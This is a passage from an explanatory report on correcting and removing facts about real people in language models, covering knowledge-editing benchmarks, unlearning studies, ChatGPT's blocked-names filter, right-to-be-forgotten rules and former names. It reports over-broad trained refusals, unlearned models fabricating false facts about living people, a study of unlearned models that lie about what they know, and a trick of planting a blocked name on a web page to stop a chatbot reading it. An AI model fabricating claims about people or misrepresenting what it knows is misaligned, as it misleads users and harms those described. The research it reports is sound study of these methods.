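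Editing researchers usually reported success rates above 90%. Most of those figures do not survive a change in how the answers are scored.

### How lenient scoring inflated the results

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, took 19,249 questions from three widely used question sets and used six editing methods to correct the answers that models got wrong. Many of the questions concern people. For example, one question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and its reworded version is who Stern's spouse was. The researchers scored the results twice, first by the usual method in editing research and then roughly as a user would judge an answer.

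These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. In the first three columns of numbers, each edit starts from the original model. In the last two, the model has received 1,000 edits one after another.

| Method | Customary scoring | Realistic scoring | Realistic, question reworded | Realistic, after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96% | 59% | 41% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
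| MEMIT | 93% | 55% | 45% | 0.2% | 0% |
| FT-M, ordinary training limited to one layer | 100% | 61% | 56% | 53% | 7% |
| MEND, a second network predicts the weight change | 94% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE, added weights hold the edits | 100% | 22% | 12% | 20% | 18% |
| GRACE, added weights hold the edits | 98% | 1% | 9% | 2% | 100% |

The average success rate for single edits is 38.5% under realistic scoring, compared with about 96% under customary scoring. Rewording lowers ROME's score by another 18 points. If a correction needs separate edits for Germany, Scholz and Merz, and each independently succeeds 59% of the time, all three succeed only about 20% of the time.

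The last two columns matter most for a company with facts about many people to correct. After 1,000 edits, only FT-M still gives the new answer for more than a fifth of them, and it has also changed 93% of the unrelated answers. The model would give the right fact for those thousand people about half the time, but its answers about everyone else would suffer. GRACE leaves unrelated answers unchanged but almost never gives the new fact.

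Yang and colleagues then changed the scoring one element at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME's score |
|---|---|
| Customary | 98.5% |
| A task instruction precedes the question, as in real use | 93.0% |
| The model has to build on its own words | 85.1% |
| Another language model judges the answer as right or wrong | 78.3% |
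| The answer runs until the model stops by itself | 55.6% |

Testers usually evaluate edited models with teacher forcing, supplying the correct words as the model answers. If the model begins with "Olaf", the tester replaces it with "Friedrich" before asking for the next word, which makes "Merz" easy to guess. The usual score also counts matching tokens, so a half-right name earns half a point.

The last change causes the largest loss. The usual scoring cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides whatever the model writes next. When an edited model was asked to name the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, it wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. In another case, it gave a correct name and then irrelevant biography. A reader who asks about a private person would see this extra text, some of which could be false.

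When a vendor or paper reports near-perfect editing, developers should ask whether the model wrote whole answers without help and whether the test used different wording from the edit.

### Knock-on facts

When Rishi Sunak became British prime minister, the right answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" changed too. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues used this example in 2023 for MQuAKE, a test whose questions require combining several facts. Models edited with the methods they tried recalled the edited facts well but failed on most of the questions that depended on them. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered fewer than one in ten correctly after editing with ROME or MEMIT.

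The failure occurs because editing the office holder does not change everything the model learned about the office. Before the change, the training text contained sentences that linked the prime minister or chancellor directly to a husband or wife, and the weights that learned those sentences stay in place. A model can then name the new chancellor in one answer and the old chancellor's wife in the next.

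A notice in the prompt has an advantage here because the model can read the new fact and reason from it. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues found that putting a new fact in the prompt handled the facts that follow from it better than the editing methods they tested. This is not a complete solution, since ERASE, a document store that also keeps its facts as text, still missed such consequences.

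### Half a million real changes

Many editing tests use invented changes, such as moving a landmark to another city, but Thede and colleagues built WikiBigEdit from real ones. A program compares successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024, collects every fact that is new or different, and turns each into a question and answer. For each one it adds a reworded question, a version in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective, and a similar fact that should not change. Before any update, the models they tested got 82% of the questions wrong.

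WikiBigEdit also has two-step questions, but only about 3.9% of the changes can be combined into one, and both steps must be new. A typical example goes from "podcast" to the iPod, which it is named after, and then to Apple, which made the iPod. The spouse question differs because Merz's marriage was already in the training text and only his office is new. The program also discards any fact with more than one recorded answer, which may remove some changes of office, since Wikidata often keeps former holders on the list. WikiBigEdit is therefore better evidence of how many facts a method can absorb than of how well it handles facts about people.

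Thede and colleagues compared editing with two general alternatives, retrieval and continued training, in which the model trains on the new facts as it did on its original text. They combined continued training with model merging, which averages the weights of differently trained copies so that the new training overwrites less of the old knowledge. They conclude that editing methods transfer poorly to this scale, and that retrieval or continued training with merging can do better even on the measures that editing researchers chose.

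Full retraining remains the most thorough correction. Anthropic, for example, first patched one fact by hand with the Trump notice and then released a model that no longer needed the patch. But retraining is expensive, and it does not help customers who have locked in an older version. It also helps famous people most. The five models that Thede and colleagues analyzed did worse on facts about subjects that seldom occur in training text.

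### The case for editing

Researchers who work on editing have several responses to these results. Yang and colleagues themselves think changing the weights has unique advantages and is worth pursuing. They tested only six representative methods, which did not include AlphaEdit.

A defender could also object that some of the failures are not failures to learn. A model that writes "Röntgen" five times has the right fact but repeats it, and the drop from 78% to 56% when answers run to their natural end is partly due to models failing to stop soon enough. GLIME's training on whole answers aims at this kind of problem. The objection has some force for single edits, but users still see the extra text, and people with common names have reason to fear a model that goes on to invent details.

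MEMIT is designed to make all its edits in a single batch, so making 1,000 edits one at a time also puts it at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues tested different batch sizes, and MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch. But no method got as many as 30% of the 1,000 edits right at any batch size they tried.

A better argument for editing is that an edit adds no computation to later answers once it is in the weights. Thede and colleagues note that retrieval adds computation to each answer and has trouble with questions that need several steps.

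The strongest argument for knowledge editing may be that the edit is part of the model's weights. A company that publishes open weights doesn't control the system prompts or search tools of the people who download them. If its model repeats an outdated claim about someone, the company can correct the claim for those users only by releasing a corrected model, and only for those who download it. The company would have few edits to make, so it could test each one by having the model write full answers to reworded questions, questions about facts that follow from the edited one, and questions about a few hundred unrelated people. It could then leave out any edit that fails.

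## Removing a fact by unlearning and name filters

Notices and knowledge editing replace an old fact with a new one. Some statements about a person, such as a home address, a private illness or an accusation that nobody ever made, have no replacement, so a developer wants the model only to stop stating them. The developer can train the model to do this, which is called unlearning, or block the statements after the model has written them.

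Removal is a poor remedy for most outdated facts. If a company removes "Olaf Scholz is the chancellor" from a model, the weights still contain nothing about Friedrich Merz's election. The model might then decline to say who the chancellor is, or it might name Armin Laschet. It might also stop stating the true fact that Scholz was chancellor in 2023. The developer should therefore correct a fact instead of removing it if there is a true, current statement that readers should get instead. Either correction or removal may suit a quashed conviction, because some people want their acquittal known and others want nobody to mention the case.

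### Training against the unwanted text

Ordinary training makes a text more probable, and the simplest form of unlearning runs that process backwards. The developer collects the unwanted statements in one set of texts and material that the model should keep in another. The loss on a set is the average of −ln p over its words, where p is the probability the model gives each word, so a familiar text has a low loss. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to

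minimize: loss(text to keep) − λ × loss(text to remove)

The minus sign means the result improves when the unwanted text becomes less probable. The number λ sets the balance between this and preserving the rest. Researchers call the method gradient difference, or gradient ascent if they leave out the text to keep.

The loss on the unwanted text has no upper limit. Lowering a word's probability from 50% to 1% raises its loss by 3.9. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raises the loss by another 4.6, although hardly any user would notice the difference. The algorithm therefore keeps lowering the text's probability long after the fact has disappeared from the answers, which can ruin unrelated answers. A variant called negative preference optimization (NPO) makes smaller updates once the text has become much less probable than it was in the original model.

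A developer can instead train the model to decline questions about a person. The developer has the model write such questions, replaces every answer with "I do not know the answer" and trains on the result. OpenAI also trains its models to decline requests for private information, such as addresses, about real people in general. A general rule like this protects even people who never file a request.

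A trained refusal can mislead, though. If an employer asks about an applicant's criminal record and the model replies that it knows of none, the employer may conclude that the applicant has no record. Replying "I can't discuss her legal history" is worse, because it suggests that she has a criminal record. The safest wording is one the model uses for every private person, whether or not anyone has asked for a removal.

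### TOFU and its invented authors

It is hard to tell whether a model has lost a fact about a real person, because nobody has a copy of the same model that never learned it. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. The researchers trained a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to remove some of the authors. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, the researchers could compare the unlearned model's behavior with that of a model trained only on the remaining authors. None of the existing methods they tried was effective.

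Other researchers soon reported better results. TOFU has versions that remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total). *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) introduced the ULD method, which scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to the comparison model when it removed two authors. On the larger versions, models treated with the older methods gave mostly nonsense answers about the removed authors.

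In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning. TOFU's main weakness as a guide to real removal requests is that the model learns everything about each invented author from 20 short answers. Facts about a real person may come from hundreds of articles that word them differently, and no company can be sure of finding every article.

### RWKU and its famous people

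Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, tested removing knowledge about 200 of the most viewed people on Wikipedia, including Stephen King. They gave each method only the person's name and the model. For methods that need training text, they had the model write descriptions of the person, then trained against those.

They tested the removal with 13,131 questions about the removed people. Some were direct questions, and others were sentences from Wikipedia with a blank to fill in. The largest group was designed to get around the removal, for example by asking in another language or by describing the person and asking for the name. Another 11,379 questions covered related facts that the model should retain. For example, after the removal of Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance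 in the film.

The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the right answer appears in the model's answer. They are averages for Llama 3 8B over 100 people, removed one at a time.

| Method | Direct questions | Blanks | Evasive questions | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 86 | 78 | 91 |
| Gradient ascent | 32 | 39 | 47 | 79 |
| NPO | 21 | 33 | 25 | 73 |
| Training to prefer false descriptions | 39 | 46 | 42 | 55 |
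| Training to decline | 13 | 73 | 23 | 67 |
| Instruction in the prompt, weights unchanged | 2 | 26 | 10 | 56 |

A perfect method would score close to 0 in the first three columns and 91 in the last, and none came near that. Training to decline shows most clearly that direct questions alone can't confirm a removal. The model stopped answering them but still filled in most of the blanks, so the facts were still in its weights. Its score on direct questions about neighboring facts also fell from 85 to 46, probably because it had learned to decline too widely.

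Training a model to prefer false descriptions is an especially bad idea for real people, since it teaches the model to make things up about them. The effect also spread to other subjects, and the model's score on a general trivia test fell from 54 to 26.

The plain instruction did best at hiding the facts in Llama 3, but its success depends on how well a model follows instructions. In Phi-3 Mini, a smaller Microsoft model, it lowered the overall score only from 52 to 36. It also damaged neighboring facts in Llama 3 almost as much as any of the training methods did.

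Jin and colleagues also tried removing several people together, and gradient ascent began to wreck the whole model at 30 people. NPO could not remove the facts without damaging the rest of the model. Training the model to decline questions about them held up better, but it leaves most of the facts in the weights. A company that receives thousands of requests would need a much more robust method.

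### One fact instead of a whole person

RWKU removes everything about a person, but someone who complains about an outdated fact usually wants only that fact removed. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) tested something closer to this. It removed only people's employers, and compared facts that had appeared often in the training text with facts that had appeared rarely.

In both groups, the model soon answered fewer than 20% of direct questions about the employers correctly. But when the test used biographies, the model that had unlearned the frequent facts was still more accurate about them (+20%). A developer who tested only with "Where does she work?" would have thought the removal had worked equally well in both groups. Accuracy on questions about other facts also dropped by 25%.

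Outdated facts are especially hard to unlearn because the training text usually repeated the old fact most. A model may stop naming the former director when asked "Who runs the hospital?" but still include the old job in a short biography of that person.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that removal can work for one wording of a question and fail for another with the same meaning. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) found that gradient ascent affects proper names more than common nouns, which often describe what someone did or was. A model could therefore lose a woman's name but keep the story of a theft linked to her, and a user might then connect the story to her again from its details.

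*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) includes an example of this with TOFU's invented authors. A question described a removed author without giving the name. After unlearning with several methods, the model still named the author, and with ULD, the method with the near-perfect score in 2024, it still gave the surname. With the paper's own method, the model gave a different name. That counts as a success in a test with invented authors, but with real people it would attach one person's history to someone else.

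Private details such as addresses and social insurance numbers should be easier to unlearn, since one person's details have little to do with another's. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these details could still be recovered from models that had supposedly unlearned them.

### Damage to neighboring facts

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning most harmed the retained texts that were closest to the removed ones in the model's hidden states. It proposes giving those texts extra weight in the set of texts to keep. For a person, the closest facts are probably about the rest of their career, their relatives and their colleagues, so a developer should include these facts in that set and test them after unlearning.

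*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* gives a second example of the damage. Jaime Vasquez, an invented author whom the researchers wanted the model to remember, writes true crime. After the researchers used gradient difference to remove other authors, the model described Vasquez's books only as "engaging narratives" in various forms. After they used NPO instead, it wrongly described Vasquez as a fiction writer.

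Unlearning can also make answers about the removed person false. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes sample answers about Stephen King from before and after unlearning. The original model correctly named *Carrie* as King's first published novel, while the unlearned model named Ernest Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*. The unlearned model also gave 2012 as the year of an award King received in 2003. The paper describes the new answers as more accurate, but they are fabrications about a living person. Jin and colleagues saw the same tendency with gradient ascent and NPO, while training to decline and the plain instruction mostly led to refusals. A refusal is nearly always the better outcome for a removal request, even if it is less complete.

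Two recent papers test more than whether the fact is gone. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) used questions about hazardous knowledge to test whether unlearned models are honest about what they know, and every existing method it tried failed in at least one respect. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) checks whether answers are plausible for a model that never learned the fact. Its method corrects the model's answers using a list of things to leave out, and it avoided most of the damage that gradient difference and NPO did to general usefulness. Neither paper's main tests were about people, so a developer would have to repeat them on biographies.

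### Removed facts can return

Removed facts can come back when a company trains a model further after release, as companies often do. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that this can happen even if the new training text is harmless and does not contain the facts. One possible explanation, cited from earlier work in *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), is that unlearning hides a fact instead of deleting it. Newer methods resist this relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO or training the model to decline to answer, but in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) even the best one fell short of a model that had never seen the facts.

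A company should therefore repeat its removal tests after every update. It cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded and trained further.

### The David Mayer episode

Unlike unlearning, a name filter leaves the model's weights unchanged and stops certain words from reaching the user. In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported tests in which the name triggered the error anywhere in a prompt, and asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards did not get around it.

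Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the errors to a hard-coded filter that probably dates from the spring of 2023, when Hood threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false claims about him. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, so products built on it could still give answers about Hood, true or false.

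The reasons for blocking the other names are partly guesswork. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, a law professor, who told 404 Media that he had not sued and had never heard from OpenAI. Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, had written about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. Zittrain, another law professor, seems to have no idea why he was on the list. Techdirt objected that Ars Technica was only speculating about the reasons. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied that OpenAI had not disputed his account.

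OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer within days and described it as a mistake by one of its tools. In a statement quoted by Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI's ChatGPT crash at the name "David Mayer"?*, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. According to Entrepreneur, ChatGPT then responded to a question about the name by saying it could refer to several people and requested more context. The other five names still caused the error at that point.

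It never became clear which David Mayer the tool was meant to protect, if any. Techdirt suggested an American theater historian in Britain whom terrorist watch lists had confused with an Islamic State member who used the name as an alias. If that guess is right, crude name matching caused him trouble both on the watch lists and in the tool.

The filter also affected everyone else called David Mayer. ChatGPT could not help them with a letter they had signed, and Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a student of that name could not have used it to sort a class list. If 200 people share a name and users ask about each of them equally often, a filter that protects one of them blocks 199 harmless questions for every question it is meant to stop. Someone could also put a blocked name on a web page to keep ChatGPT from reading the page to its users.

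A name filter can also harm the person it protects. Blocking Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from correctly identifying him as the whistleblower in the bribery scandal. The filter also drew attention to the people it covered, because users compiled a list of the blocked names and newspapers printed it.

A narrower filter would avoid much of this. It could block an answer only when the name appears with both the unwanted fact and a detail that identifies the person, such as a town. It would then allow answers about another David Mayer, and answers about the right one on a different subject. But a narrower filter is also more likely to miss something, such as an answer that identifies a woman as the former head of a village post office without naming her. A second model that reads the whole answer before the user does could catch more of these, though it would add some delay and make its own mistakes.

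### The right to be forgotten

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data, known as the right to be forgotten. The right has exceptions, for example where the public interest requires keeping the data. It is separate from the right to have false data corrected.

The best-known case on the right to be forgotten was about an old fact. Searching Google for Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, still brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced sale over debts he had long since settled. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google could have to drop such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper was entitled to keep the notices online. In 2019, the court added that Google had to do so on its European versions but not worldwide. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do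 What You Think* that the 2014 ruling required Google to hide information from searchers, not necessarily to delete it from storage.

OpenAI accepts removal requests on similar grounds. Under its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone can apply, with or without an account, if ChatGPT's information about them is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. Applicants must supply links to the chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. The company weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and is more likely to keep information connected with a public role.

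When OpenAI reviews a removal request, it can count clearly outdated information in favor of removal, especially if a court decision or another authoritative source settles the matter. For criminal convictions, it may consider the outcome of the proceedings, the time that has passed and whether the information is up to date. OpenAI does not investigate disputed facts, so someone whose conviction was quashed should attach the judgment to the request.

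The page does not promise a particular result or explain how OpenAI keeps the information out of answers. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, states that the company considers requests for correction or removal in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". OpenAI had earlier claimed that it could not correct the false date of birth at issue in the complaint. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, told Fortune (2024) that he was the unnamed public figure in that complaint.

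Removing a fact from ChatGPT also leaves the original web pages in place, and ChatGPT can search the web. Even if the weights no longer contain an old accusation, it can reappear in an answer when a search finds the article. Removal therefore has to cover search results as well as stored knowledge.

### Whether unlearning does what the law asks

Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, argue that unlearning cannot be a general answer to such legal demands. Their main distinction is between removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs.

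Strictly removing a person's data means training a new model without it, since nobody can pick that data out of the weights. Besides paying for the training, a company would have to decide which documents are relevant and find them all. The paper's example is a request to remove images of one person, which leaves unclear whether to remove family photos that include other people. A newspaper report on a trial with several defendants raises the same difficulty.

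Even a perfectly retrained model may output information that someone wanted removed. It can produce a phone number it never encountered, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It can also infer a person's illness by combining details in the prompt with what it learned about similar people. Suppression, by contrast, leaves the data in the weights, and a filter needs a record of the information it is supposed to block. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full compliance and want regulators to judge companies by whether they make reasonable efforts.

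The argument is strongest when a person objects to their data being used for training. It is weaker when the complaint is about an outdated statement, because the harm then comes from ChatGPT's answer to an employer and not from its weights. Bogen and colleagues largely grant this, since they consider output suppression the closest match to the 2019 ruling on Google. It is still disputed whether Article 17 applies to a trained model at all.

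Their hardest examples concern broad ideas without clear boundaries, such as "Spiderman", so they may not apply to a specific fact like a home address. The private-information study supports this distinction by describing different people's details as largely separate, but it also found that the supposedly removed details could be recovered. A career or a criminal case is closer to the Spiderman example than an address is, because it is spread over many articles.

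A company might object that retraining for every request is disproportionate. Bogen and colleagues agree that it would be an undue burden, but mention that a company could handle many requests in one retraining. Companies train new models regularly anyway, so they could filter an outdated statement immediately and leave its source documents out of the next model's training text. Cost alone may not excuse a company that does neither, since the European regulators' task force rejected technical impossibility as a defense.

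## People who have changed their names

Unlike an old job title, a former name still identifies the same person. A model trained before someone changed their name can use the name they have given up, or it can treat the old and new names as two people and split their career between them.

### Five kinds of name change

| Reason | Example | Name to use | Mention the former name? |
|---|---|---|---|
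| Marriage or divorce | Angela Merkel, born Angela Kasner | the one she uses now | when it helps readers find earlier work |
| Becoming pope or monarch | Leo XIV, formerly Robert Prevost | the new one | yes |
| An artist's choice | Ye, formerly Kanye West | the new one | yes, since many readers know only the old one |
| Gender transition | the actor Elliot Page | the new one, for every period of life | only if the public knew the person by it, and then once |
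| Safety | a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband | the one the user gives | never |

A new pope's name change is the easiest case, because news reports give both names on the day of the election. Name changes through marriage and divorce are harder. Angela Merkel took her first husband's surname and kept it after their divorce in 1982, so a model should not infer from a divorce alone that a woman has gone back to her earlier name.

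A model often has two names for a person but no reason for the change. If the person is private, the model should allow for the possibility that they changed their name to escape danger. Readers lose little if the model leaves out a maiden name, but telling a stalker which name to look for can't be undone. Giving both first names can also reveal a gender transition.

### Why models use the former name

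Most of the text about a person who changed names mid-career predates the change. Old reviews of Ye's albums still say "Kanye West", and nobody corrects them because they were right when published.

Former names also keep turning up in new text. Journalists stop describing someone as the current chancellor once that person leaves office, but a scientist who cites a paper from 2009 copies the author's name as it stood in 2009, and later authors may copy it from that reference list. *High level principles for name changes in publishing*, a guest article on the website of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, warns that such citations keep accumulating. It therefore asks publishers to check for recurrences regularly instead of correcting a name once. Databases add further copies, and *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) mentions Google Scholar, a search engine for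 academic papers, as a place where names persist without people's consent.

A model's training data may also contain no sentence that connects a person's old and new names. Newspapers reported Ye's change, but many publishers now change a transgender author's name without publishing a notice, to protect the author. A model trained on both versions of the papers can then mistake one chemist for two people, one who stopped publishing in 2018 and another who started in 2019.

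### Choosing a name

If a model has learned a person's current name, it should use it, including for events before the change. If it has learned only the former name, it cannot detect from its weights that the name is out of date, so it should favor the name in its input over the one from training. When a user's letter or a company's staff list calls someone Nora, the model should write Nora, even if its training text gives that person another first name.

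A user may also ask about someone by a former name. For Ye, the model can refer to "Ye, formerly Kanye West" so that the user knows it has the right person. For a private person, the model should answer questions about material that carries the former name without volunteering the new one. If a user asks it to find out what a private person calls herself now, the model should refuse, because an abusive ex-husband would make the same request.

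A search for one of a person's names may miss work listed under the other. The model can search for each name separately and compare employers, fields and co-authors to check whether the results are about the same person. It should not put both names of a private person into one query, because that reveals the link between them to the search company.

Under the September 2026 system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude does not use a name for the user that the user has not given, even one it could infer from an email address, username or handle. The stated reason is that a name Claude supplies "is a claim about who someone is", which Claude cannot verify. This is sensible because someone who married or transitioned last year may still write from an address that an employer created ten years ago, and a greeting based on it would use their former name. If a letter needs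 a signature, the model can leave a blank or ask.

The rule covers only the user. A developer could extend it to other people, so that a model summarizing an email thread takes names from the signatures rather than the addresses.

### Wikipedia's test

Wikipedia's editors have argued about former names since at least 2015, and their guideline, reproduced in Wikipedia's explanatory essay on gender identity, is the most detailed one available to a developer. If a living transgender or non-binary person was notable (prominent enough for a Wikipedia article) under a former name, the opening sentence of their biography gives that name after "born" or "formerly". Otherwise, the name should not appear on any page, even if reliable sources have printed it.

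Elliot Page and Chelsea Manning, the former US soldier who leaked military documents, were notable before they changed their names, so their biographies include their former names. The actor Laverne Cox and the former US health official Rachel Levine became notable afterwards, so theirs do not. In 2020, editors applied the same test to the actor Nicole Maines and left out her former name, although reliable sources had discussed it.

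Wikipedia's test is useful for a model because it depends on whether readers knew the person by the former name, not on whether the name is easy to find. A search engine will return a former name that appeared once in a local newspaper, and a model that repeats whatever reliable sources contain will repeat it too. Most people a chatbot's users ask about have no Wikipedia article under any name, so a model applying the test would nearly always leave the former name out.

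The guideline covers other details that come up in model answers:

- Outside the person's own biography, an article about earlier work uses the current name. It adds the former one in parentheses or a footnote if the person was notable under the credited name.
- Editors paraphrase a quotation that contains a former name, or replace the name in square brackets.
- Citations keep the author's name as printed. For a notable author, an editor may write "X (writing as Y)".
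- Editors do not add or substitute the current name in a citation if the two names have no public connection and linking them would out the person.

The former-name rules apply to living transgender and non-binary people, not to Ye or Leo XIV. They leave some judgment to the editor, since people can disagree about who was notable.

### How publishers change names on old papers

Publishers once refused most requests to update authors' names on published papers, in order to preserve the "version of record", according to *Navigating name changes in scholarly authorship*, an article from the publishers' association STM. COPE's *Summary of issue of concern raised to the Facilitation and Integrity subcommittee* describes a dispute in which a transgender author asked a journal to update the byline of a paper several years old. The journal replied that the name had been correct at the time of publication,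 and offered to add a note explaining the name change if all co-authors consented. The author objected to asking the co-authors. The journal eventually changed the byline and added a note that a change had been made, without giving details.

The journal's first argument makes former names hard to class as outdated facts, because what it printed years ago does not change. But readers take a byline as the name of the person who did the work, rather than as a statement about the past, so a former name there is out of date.

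Large publishers now change authors' names on published articles on request. Elsevier's *Inclusive author name change policy* allows this without a note for transgender authors and others with a strong need for privacy, and with a published correction for authors who have less need of it. Springer Nature's *Inclusive Name Change Policy* lets authors choose between a silent change and a public correction. Taylor & Francis explains in *Author name changes for published articles* that a correction notice, the usual way of telling readers about a change, would draw attention to the new name.

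Publishers make these changes only in their own papers. IOP Publishing's *Name change policy* says the company changes the name in the article but cannot update citations to it or guarantee changes in other databases. Staff instructions at Rockefeller University Press also exclude references, but include alerting Google Scholar. Clarivate, which runs the citation database Web of Science, will replace a name in its records once the published paper shows the new one.

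Science Editor (2021) reported that one author's name-change request to the American Chemical Society involved 106 papers going back to 1971. If, for illustration, each correction had a 95% chance of reaching every database that copied the paper, about five papers would still carry the former name somewhere, and the chance that none did would be 0.4%. A model with web search is therefore likely to find former names even when the author and publisher have corrected every paper.

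### What the misgendering studies measured

Misgendering means referring to people with words that do not fit their gender, such as a transgender person's former name. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI models use the right pronouns.

Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*, wrote 2,880 sentence openings such as "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film." They had GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and ChatGPT continue the text and checked whether the pronoun stayed the same. The models made the most errors with newer pronouns such as "xe" and "fae", fewer with singular "they", and the fewest with "he" and "she". Because Casey is invented, the models had no old facts to rely on. The test therefore measures how well a model follows the information in its prompt, which matters when a user supplies a new name, but not whether the model keeps using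 an old name.

Even for pronouns, the result depends on the method. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested six models on three question sets using two methods. One compared the probabilities a model gave to different pronouns, and the other checked the first pronoun the model used when writing freely. The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of the items. People who read 2,400 of the outputs also found behavior that the automatic check cannot capture, such as avoiding pronouns altogether or adding gendered words.

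*MISGENDERMENDER* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2024) is the study closest to a test of whether models use former names. It had GPT-4, PaLM and Vicuna write short biographies and sentences about 30 well-known transgender and non-binary people chosen from Wikidata. Human annotators, who had each person's current name, pronouns and former name, marked 263 of the 1,032 passages (25.5%) as misgendering, which included using a former name.

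The researchers wrote the prompts to produce difficult cases, so that figure is not the rate at which users met the problem, even in 2024. The count also combines names with pronouns. The researchers treated any birth name that differed from the current name as the former name, which would miss a former professional name that was not the person's birth name, even one used for years.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 as a way to correct misgendering. It fixed the misgendering in 97% of its edits and made unnecessary changes in 4.6% of cases. It was much worse at noticing that a correction was needed. On model-written text, it scored 55.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many cases a detector finds with how many of the cases it flags are right. GPT-4 needed each person's former name in the prompt to do this, so a company using such a checker would have to keep a list of former names.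 Several of the 33 people the researchers surveyed feared that others could use such lists to target them. The study avoided this problem by including only public figures who had openly declared their gender.

A direct test would ask questions that don't contain the name, such as "Who played the title role in *Juno*?", and check whether the answer gives Elliot Page's current name. Popes and artists could serve as comparisons, to separate the ordinary lag after a name change from anything specific to transgender people. *Queer In AI* (2023) describes a tool that looks up each title in a paper's reference list in three databases and flags author lists that don't match. The same check would work on references written by a model, although it would miss a former name that the database also still lists.

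In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) surveyed 120 transgender and non-binary people and held workshops with 20 experts. Participants objected to models that treat them as a taboo subject, which a model would do if it refused to discuss transgender people to avoid using their former names. They also objected to answers that dwell on a person's transition. A biography that explains a former name unnecessarily would do this.

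### Privacy against a traceable record

One reason not to mention a former name is that disclosure can lead to harassment, discrimination at work, assault and, in some places, prison, according to the COPE article. *The Case for Retroactive Author Name Changes* explains that without such changes, transgender authors must either give up their earlier publications or out themselves by claiming them. Being called by a former name also hurts in itself. The psychologist Abbie Goldberg, in Clark University's *Deadnaming*, describes it as "at the very least" invasive and unwanted.

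On the other side, *Why we sometimes need to deadname* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, argues that readers need to know when works have the same author. P.A. Payutto, Phra Rajavaramuni and Somdet Phra Buddhaghosacariya are all names for the same Buddhist monk, and anyone who reads his books as the work of three people will misunderstand them. The post also argues that many people don't know that Caitlyn Jenner won an Olympic gold medal, but that most would if they knew her former first name.

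The monk's example is convincing, but nobody wants those names kept secret. Jenner's is weaker, since "Caitlyn Jenner, who won the Olympic decathlon in 1976" gives the fact without the former name. Wikipedia's test would allow the name there anyway. In scholarship, identifiers can mostly replace former names as a way to link a researcher's work, though they help little with old printed books. A researcher keeps the same ORCID iD through any change of name, and a paper keeps the same DOI, its permanent identification number, when IOP changes the byline.

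Deciding whether to link a person's old and new names is harder when their past conduct matters to others. A patient may want to know whether a surgeon lost a license under another name, and voters may want to know a candidate's history. In January 2024, a transgender candidate in Ohio was kept off the ballot because she had not disclosed her birth name, which state law required. But laws and professional registers limit who must disclose what, and to whom, while a chatbot that links names for anyone who asks has no such limits. The chatbot should refer the patient to the medical register. If established news organizations have already reported that a swindler is operating under a new name, the model can give both names because the public has a strong interest in knowing them.

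### A researcher's biography from start to finish

Suppose a conference organizer asks an assistant with web search for a short biography of one of the speakers, a fictional chemist named Nora Lindqvist.

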